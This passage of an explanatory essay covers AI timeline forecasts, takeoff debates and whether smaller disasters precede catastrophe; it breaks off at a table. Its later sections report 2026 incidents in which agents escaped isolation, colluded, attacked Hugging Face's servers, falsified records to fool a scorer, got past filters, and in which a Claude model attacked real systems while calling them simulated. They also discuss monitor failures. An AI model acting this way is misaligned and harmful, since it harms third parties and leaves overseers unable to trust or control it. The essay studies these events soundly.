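The simplest way to estimate when dangerous capabilities would arrive was to ask the people who build AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, following similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labour"). Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

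The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. The 2016 figure for labour comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the answers of 352 researchers.

| Survey | Machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

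Researchers' forecast for when machine intelligence would arrive hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks included in both of the last two surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their long-range forecasts more than their forecasts for the next decade.

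Grace and colleagues don't know why the two columns differ so much. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job at about the same time, yet respondents expected the jobs to take much longer. One possible reason is that the question about all jobs came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real cases may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

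Another choice of wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half the respondents were asked when machine intelligence would reach given probabilities, and they expected an even chance in 17 years. The other half were asked how likely it was by given years, and their answers implied an even chance in 34 years. That difference is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift was probably still real, because even 34 years is less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion was moving than of when machine intelligence would arrive.

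### Calculating the date from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate the date instead. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed, using the methods of 2020, by multiplying three quantities:

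training computation = computation per subjective second × horizon length × number of samples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra thought a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The number of samples depends on the model's size, and she expected the model to have slightly fewer parameters (adjustable internal values) than the brain has synapses.

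Horizon length is how much data a model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. It may be about a second for writing grammatical English, a few minutes for handling customer calls, and years for abilities that evolution shaped over generations. With a horizon of 1,000 seconds and 20 trillion samples, for example, training would take 10¹⁶ × 10³ × (2 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10³² operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³.

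Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, so she considered short, medium and long horizons separately. She also considered three other comparisons with biology and gave each a weight, according to Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
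| Short horizon | Samples of one second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Samples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Samples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | Higher | 10% |

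Counting up from the lowest anchor, the weights pass 50% at the medium horizon, so the middle estimate is somewhere around 10³⁴ operations.

Cotra's last step was to estimate when a developer could afford the required computation. She assumed that, from 2025, the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends multiply the useful computation a developer can afford by about 2.5 each year, or by a thousand every eight years. Combining these trends with the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

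Growth this fast reduces how much the choice of anchor affects the forecast date. A horizon a thousand times longer delays the date by only about eight years. Even the lifetime and evolution anchors, which differ by a factor of ten trillion, would give dates only 33 years apart if the trends could continue that long. An error in the growth rate shifts the date for every anchor, and can easily shift it by more than the choice of anchor does.

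In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. She had originally assumed that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If AI made that research ten times faster, developers could finish ten years of work on an AI scientist in one. It also seemed possible to automate AI research with short-horizon training, which requires less computation. Useful products based on language models had been slow to appear, which moved her estimate later, but by a smaller amount. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed a year later seem to have expected AI research to be automated late. When they named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do, they chose jobs in computing and mathematics more often than any other kind.

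By 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's trends. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was close on spending and prices but far too cautious about algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had forecast. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than that, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Overall, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold. Going from 10²³ to 10³⁴ operations takes about 20 years at the forecast rate and about 11 at the actual rate.

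Much the same method has produced dates about sixty years apart. John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model and got 2030. The organisers of the 2022 tournament put its superforecasters' expectations about prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and got about 2090.

None of this shows whether the anchors' estimate of 10³⁴ operations is too high or too low, because AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method, partly because he expected researchers to discover a different approach before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such discovery has happened so far, but he was right to expect an earlier date.

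### Why people who knew the same model disagreed

*AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023 by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, compared forecasts of when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years (about 2027), Cotra gave 13 (about 2036), and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40 (about 2063).

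Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their forecasts on computing power, but Kokotajlo's estimate of how much AI would need was a few factors of ten lower. He thought developers could train a model mostly on short tasks and add a few long ones at the end. Cotra agreed that this was the most likely route but expected more obstacles. Models were still bad at learning new things from a few examples, and they behaved erratically in unusual situations. Useful products had also taken about two years longer to appear than she had pictured.

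Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how eagerly companies would pursue the fastest route to AGI. But he thought much of the delay came from making products that suited ordinary customers, which a company could skip for tools it used itself. He guessed that his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with an AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra thought the first systems that seemed to do an engineer's job would give a much smaller boost, because a company would have to reorganise its work around them.

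In 2023, AI developers could still scale up quickly by buying more of the available chips, but within a few years they would need the chip industry to expand, which is slower. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive after. Cotra added that almost any doubt about a four-year forecast should push it later, because there is so little room for AI to arrive sooner.

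Erdil's date was later mainly because he trusted the model less. He said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he fully accepted it, but he gave only a 50% chance that it captured most of what mattered. Suppose the chance by 2036 is 50% and the chance by 2063 is 80% if the model is right, but the chance by 2063 is only 20% if it is wrong. Someone who thinks the model is equally likely to be right or wrong would put the chance by 2063 at (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%. Doubt about the model can therefore move the median from 2036 to 2063 without any disagreement about chips or algorithms.

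Erdil also distrusted arguments with extraordinary conclusions and expected projects to take longer than planned. Kokotajlo replied that expecting delays makes little sense for an established trend. After decades of steady improvement in chips, he argued, nobody assumes that the rate will halve tomorrow because plans usually slip.

A reviewer later judged, in a review posted under *AI Timelines*, that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario and that Kokotajlo had predicted somewhat too much progress for 2024. The reviewer's own view had moved from near Cotra's to about halfway between hers and Kokotajlo's.

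### How sudden it would be

People could agree on when AI would match humans and still disagree about what would happen next. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about this at length. Christiano expected progress to be mostly continuous, because many people work on any valuable technology and each improvement is usually small. He thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how big a jump DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had been. He suggested checking a graph of chess programs' strength over time for a noticeable jump when neural networks were introduced.

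Later in the debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned whether the history of small innovations was relevant, since past inventions can't change whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person without enormous computing power. The history is still evidence of how often researchers overlook something so valuable, and it makes a sudden jump less likely without ruling one out.

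In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had proposed a way to tell who was right. Takeoff would count as slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. For example, takeoff would be slow if the economy grew from 100 to 200 between 2030 and 2034 and then reached 400 in 2035. It would be fast if the economy had grown only to 115 by 2034 and then doubled to 230 in 2035.

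"Slow" is a misleading word for the first case, because a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3%. The test measures economic output, which could lag behind what AI can do. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system might take over and kill everyone while growth was still ordinary, so the test would never produce a result.

Tom Davidson's model, published in 2023, shows how progress could be continuous and still very fast. Davidson added to Cotra's calculation a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research before it can do all the research itself. In the dialogue, Kokotajlo described what this might look like. At first, coding assistants make engineers slightly faster. Later, every researcher has a team of virtual engineers who work at ten times human speed and sometimes make stupid mistakes. By the end, a million AI systems do the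 research while people watch. The feedback loop brought the model's median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do about a fifth of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main period of change in his model lasts three or four years and would bring more warnings than a sudden takeover. Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would be continuous, but by his estimate governments would have about one American presidential term to respond.

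Whether the feedback would be that strong depends on what else limits research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan argues that the outside world slows AI down. Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent must wait for it to fail in real conditions before they can correct it, and the public may not want to be test subjects. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in those products, but it applies less well to AI research, much of which a company can test on its own computers. The more obvious limit on that research is the supply of chips, since faster engineers don't produce more of them. Kokotajlo thought better algorithms alone could still bring rapid progress.

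AI researchers generally considered a rapid takeoff possible but unlikely. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. These answers had barely changed since 2016. Researchers revised their estimates of when machines would match people during the year of ChatGPT, but apparently not their estimates of how quickly machines would then surpass them.

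### How the tournament's forecasts fared

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute carried out the first large test of earlier forecasts by scoring the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had an answer by then. Four were about how well AI would perform on tests. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
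| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This counts against the superforecasters' expectation that change would be slow, although passing a mathematics test is far less than transforming an economy.

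The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real cost was $7.50. Although the AI and climate experts were largely different people, the results suggest that specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. That could explain why the experts made better forecasts about AI, where progress was rapid.

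Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The two groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended existing trends.

Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk, so the scores don't show whose views on such risks to trust. This evidence is limited, because most of the questions weren't about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to someone's judgement of superintelligence.

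More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts in 2026

Many recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It differs from Cotra's horizon length, which describes how a model learns. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its figures for recent models downward by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

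METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true horizons of the newest models are unknown. An AI with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and real work is often harder to define and check than test tasks, so such an AI can't necessarily replace an employee for two days.

The rate of growth is uncertain too. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach one working month around the start of 2027 at the faster rate, or around the start of 2028 at the slower one. These dates are only a year apart, so somebody who trusts the trend will expect AI to be able to do month-long tasks soon at either rate.

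The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has built its model around this trend. The model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once its horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months, though the equivalent figure on METR's scale could be very different. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group said its timelines had become slightly shorter.

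The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it does arrive this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' overall median date must be later than 2050.

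Part of the gap arises because the groups are forecasting different things. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which requires much more than writing software. But someone who expects a rapid takeoff thinks AI will reach that level in the other occupations within a few years of automating coding, while the panel's dates make more sense if that takes decades. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, as both groups did in 2022.

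## Whether smaller disasters would come first

If AI improves over years, weaker systems will probably do some damage before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. Metaculus forecasters also expected this in early 2025. But early damage makes a catastrophe less likely only if people see a dangerous system misbehave and then respond effectively. Optimists expected increasingly serious accidents to alarm people into acting in time. Pessimists expected either no warning or warnings that developers would respond to with superficial fixes.

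### Whether a dangerous system would reveal itself

Developers have a financial reason to deploy an AI system as soon as it is useful, which may be well before the system can predict that misbehaving will get it shut down. Its early attempts to cheat or gain power should therefore be clumsy and easy to spot.

The pessimists replied that a system able to do great harm could also hide its intentions, because both require it to plan ahead and understand people. Suppose AI becomes able to do serious damage in 2030 and able to hide its intentions reliably in 2033. People would have three years to see it misbehave. If progress were ten times faster, they would have less than four months. If AI learned to hide its intentions before it could do serious damage, there might be no warning.

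Some researchers thought a system would not need to be especially clever to look aligned when it wasn't. A system that planned far ahead might also give fewer warnings than a short-sighted one. In Christiano's story of the automated factory, people learn of a problem when the factory colludes with its auditors and reports sales that never happened. If the factory and the auditing systems had foreseen that somebody would eventually check the revenue, they could have behaved honestly until nobody could stop them.

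### Whether people would respond

An accident that stops short of catastrophe doesn't prove that a catastrophe was possible, so one person may see it as a warning and another as a bug that the developers have already fixed.

Some pessimists cited COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that a smaller disaster would prompt an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, dismisses as a fantasy the idea that a big enough shock would bring the world to its senses. It suggests that people might respond to an AI disaster as they did to the pandemic, which most agree they handled badly. Soares had earlier pointed out that even after the pandemic, governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although hardly anyone profits from them. He argued that stopping AI development would be much harder, because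 companies make a great deal of money from it.

Governments have handled some other dangers well. They prepared for the Y2K bug, track asteroids, and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The COVID-19 pandemic is also an imperfect test of how governments would respond to an AI disaster, since people never agreed that a laboratory had caused it. An AI disaster would be harder to dismiss if investigators could trace it to a particular system.

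A response could also make things worse if strict rules slowed the most careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them. A series of medium-sized disasters might also damage governments and public trust so badly that people would be less able to prevent the next one.

### How "hackable" alignment is

In 2021 two researchers comparing takeover scenarios asked how far developers could correct misaligned systems with short-term fixes, such as closer monitoring or changes to what training rewards. They called this the "hackability" of alignment and argued that an intermediate level of it was the most dangerous.

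| Where short-term fixes work | What happens to accidents | What probably follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On all systems | They become rarer because the systems are better | Developers reach safe advanced AI by trial and error |
| Only on weaker systems | They become rarer for a while, so people give AI more power | A more capable system fails and nobody can correct it |
| On almost no systems | They continue and get worse | People may stop before AI can cause a catastrophe |

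Successful fixes can be dangerous if they make people confident enough to build systems on which those fixes no longer work. Fixes that keep failing might be safer, but only if people respond to the failures. In Christiano's scenario of systems that seek influence, fixes mostly fail and accidents get worse, yet competition keeps people deploying AI anyway. In a very fast takeoff, how well fixes work would hardly matter, because developers would have no time to try any.

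The first two rows of the table would be difficult to tell apart while accidents were becoming rarer. Suppose a company detects 100 cases of cheating in a month, penalises its AI for them, and detects only ten the next month. The AI may have mostly stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat where the company doesn't look. The company can't find out which by counting detected cases, so it needs another way to check what the AI is doing.

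### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained control of some of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

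Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. They had already found how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI compares their behaviour to that of the CoastRunners boat-racing agent.

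The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused, but most carried on. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Whether the agents tried to hide their actions matters a great deal to the dispute over warning shots. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, which agents had planted to test a way of disguising what they did. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the entries could also have misled a person reading the records, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

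Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs of its own or failed to act on them. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled a later security problem did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team closed a known loophole and rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate,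 and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

In this case a repair restored confidence and a larger failure followed, much as the pessimists had feared. But the security team had repaired a server, not the agents' tendency to cheat, so the episode doesn't show that alignment fixes fail. OpenAI thinks some such fixes would have worked. In later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around them when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Because OpenAI had improved that monitoring after studying the attack, this doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

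### The breaches that Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and it later found a fourth from January. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercises connected.

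In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model then used a password from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated, and Anthropic at first thought this explained the model's behaviour.

Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Other copies of Mythos 5 looked at the same evidence without the preceding context and were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attack to biased reasoning, which led the model to interpret evidence in ways that let it continue, and to a reckless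 determination to finish the task. The company found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks, worked together or tried to hide their actions.

These incidents were easy to miss even though the models were not hiding their actions. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January incident, and its pre-release audits had not found misalignment this severe. Its new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for dangerous behaviour, would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to classify the attack as causing no real harm.

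Anthropic also had some evidence that developers could correct the problem. It suspected that models became reckless partly because some training tasks rewarded cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that researchers tested this by training a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

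Removing the bad tasks was harder than identifying the cause. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped making changes for about a month in April and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use. Even then, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking, which could make future warnings harder to see.

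In a simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models attacked only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These incidents support the prediction that there would be many smaller failures, but they don't show how quickly such failures were becoming more common, since METR and the developers were also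 looking harder for them.

### What the companies stopped and restarted

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the pause lasted two weeks. On 26 August OpenAI said that some work was slowly resuming under stricter controls, but that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It kept many other projects paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and gave priority to work on safety and alignment.

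Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside parties, and briefly paused its own. It also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending human review or better monitoring.

Both companies chose what to pause and when to restart, and neither stopped developing AI altogether. But OpenAI said its measures significantly delayed its research. That is more than the most pessimistic forecasters might have expected from companies in a race, especially after incidents that killed nobody.

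The new controls soon failed. On 20 September an agent in training got past one of OpenAI's internet filters and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

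The second response was broader than the first, although the new incident seems to have done much less harm. This fits the optimists' prediction that repeated failures would make developers more cautious. It also shows that OpenAI had restarted training before its controls were good enough.

### Whether these were warning shots

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The attack fits the ordinary meaning of the term, because it revealed a danger without causing a catastrophe. Before 2025, however, some writers used the term only for an event that would change the minds of half the sceptics or make most policymakers want to stop AI development. Nothing suggests that the incidents of 2026 did either.

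The attack also did not settle the best shared crux from the 2023 project, whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The agents acquired resources by taking control of other people's servers. But many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down.

The incidents fit the gradual view of AI risk best. Christiano had imagined AI systems colluding to make their results look good, and the agents at OpenAI worked together to fool a scorer. He had also expected developers to respond with more monitoring, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. In his story, disaster comes only because the monitoring eventually fails, and it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

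The behaviour of these agents is harder to reconcile with the view that a sudden takeover would come without warning. They broke into other organisations' systems, and some falsified records, while they were still too weak to escape the consequences. Yudkowsky could reply that they were pursuing higher scores, not a takeover. A system that wanted power and could plan well would have had good reason to avoid attracting attention.

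Some sceptics had predicted that people would notice harmful AI and respond before it became catastrophic. People did contain the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was small. But OpenAI found out about the attack after the victim did, and some of the organisations that Claude had attacked learned of this only when Anthropic told them.

An investigator at OpenAI later warned that the next group of agents might hide its actions much better. The agents in July had worked out how to falsify their own records, but they used the technique against a scorer that never read those records. The technique would be far more dangerous if used to deceive the people investigating the agents.

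## How definitions and arithmetic changed the answer

Two forecasters could agree about everything that happened in 2026 and about what AI will do next, and still report very different chances of a catastrophe. The questions in published forecasts sounded alike but differed in how much harm counted as a catastrophe, what the forecaster had to assume, and which events counted as caused by AI.

### How much harm counts

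Suppose a forecaster considers three possible disasters this century. She gives 1% to human extinction, 3% to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity but that the rest recover from, and 7% to a permanent loss of control to AI without any deaths. Her forecast is then 1% for extinction, 4% for a catastrophe, which includes the first two disasters, and 8% for an existential catastrophe, which includes the first and third.

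The threshold also affects how far apart two groups seem to be. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed by ten percentage points for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and by less than three for extinction, but the ratio between them was larger for extinction.

The threshold matters less to people who think an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would probably kill everyone. Hadshar lists estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom of 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for it causing extinction. Metaculus users gave a 3.99% chance to an AI catastrophe and a 1.9% chance to one that killed more than 95% of humanity.

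### What the forecaster has to assume

Researchers who took the 2020 survey had to assume that an existential catastrophe had happened, so their answers were shares of the risk. A scenario's probability is its share multiplied by the total chance of a catastrophe. If two people both give misuse a 40% share, but one puts the total risk at 2% and the other at 50%, their probabilities for a misuse catastrophe are 0.8% and 20%.

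Other forecasts assume that AGI arrives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. The Future Fund, a foundation that ran an essay contest on AI risk in 2022, gave 15% for a similar outcome. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in that contest, pointed out that the two figures could be consistent. The Future Fund assumed that someone had built AGI and didn't require the catastrophe to happen by 2070, while Carlsmith's figure allowed for AGI never arriving. Hadshar calculates that, without assuming AGI, the Future Fund's views implied a risk of about 5.8% by 2070, which is close to Carlsmith's figure.

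The way a question defines the event that people must assume also matters. When the tournament's organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, they meant that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6%. It was 3% when the organisers instead asked them to suppose that, in some year by 2070, the world economy had exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave 1% in both cases. So few experts answered that the difference may be partly due to chance. But some experts may have found an economic boom less alarming because it doesn't necessarily require machines that can do everything people can.

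### What counts as caused by AI

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity this century would be 4% without AI, and AI raises it to 5% by making missiles easier to find. A forecaster who counts only the difference AI makes would attribute one percentage point to it. Another might attribute all five points to AI, if it helped plan every such war. A third might attribute none, because people gave the orders and the weapons were nuclear.

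The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to decide for themselves how to count such cases. Their written arguments about AI risk included scenarios in which armed forces rely too heavily on AI and stumble into a nuclear war, and others in which AI systems release a deadly pathogen. One team distinguished the danger of AGI from that of more limited AI used in already dangerous areas, such as war and biology. Carlsmith, by contrast, counted only disasters in which AI systems themselves seek power, and left out those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

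If forecasters had counted the same war under both AI and nuclear weapons, their estimates for separate causes should add up to more than their estimate for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural events such as asteroid impacts add up to about 8%. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause, which the organisers asked about separately, was 9.05%. This comparison gives no sign of double counting but can't rule it out, because medians need not add up and the total includes causes the organisers didn't ask about individually.

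### Which disaster gets there first

Forecasters can also agree on how dangerous each pathway is and still disagree about which disaster is most likely to happen first. Suppose misuse causes a catastrophe at a constant rate of 1% a year from the start of 2025, and a takeover happens at a rate of 5% a year, but only after AGI arrives. The forecast ends at the first catastrophe or in 2050, whichever comes first.

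Let *m* be the misuse rate, *k* the takeover rate, *a* the number of years until AGI, and *T* the 25 years until 2050. Then:

chance of takeover first = e^(−m × a) × k ÷ (k + m) × [1 − e^(−(k + m) × (T − a))]

The first factor is the chance that no misuse catastrophe happens before AGI. The second is takeover's share of the risk after AGI, which is five-sixths here. The third is the chance that at least one of the two dangers strikes between AGI and 2050. For misuse, the second factor becomes m ÷ (k + m), and one adds the chance of a misuse catastrophe before AGI:

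chance of misuse first = [1 − e^(−m × a)] + e^(−m × a) × m ÷ (k + m) × [1 − e^(−(k + m) × (T − a))]

| AGI arrives in | Takeover first | Misuse first | Neither by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| 2045 | 18% | 22% | 61% |

The rates are invented to show how the order can reverse. When AGI comes late, misuse becomes more likely than a takeover to be the first disaster, even though it is no more dangerous in any given year. This is because there are fifteen more years in which misuse could happen but a takeover could not, and only five years left for a takeover.

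If both forecasters answered a survey that told them to assume a catastrophe by 2050, takeover's share would be 78% for the one who expected AGI in 2030 and 45% for the one who expected it in 2045. A reader might conclude that they disagreed about how hard AI is to control, when they disagreed only about when AGI would arrive.

The deadline has a similar effect. If AGI arrives in 2045 but the forecast runs until 2100, takeover has a 66% chance of coming first and misuse has a 31% chance. A forecaster could therefore name misuse as the main danger for one deadline and takeover for another without changing any beliefs. Real rates would not be constant, and better AI would probably make misuse more dangerous too, so the main danger might switch at a different date or not at all.

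### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith reached his 5% by splitting the path to catastrophe into six premises and multiplying their probabilities. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
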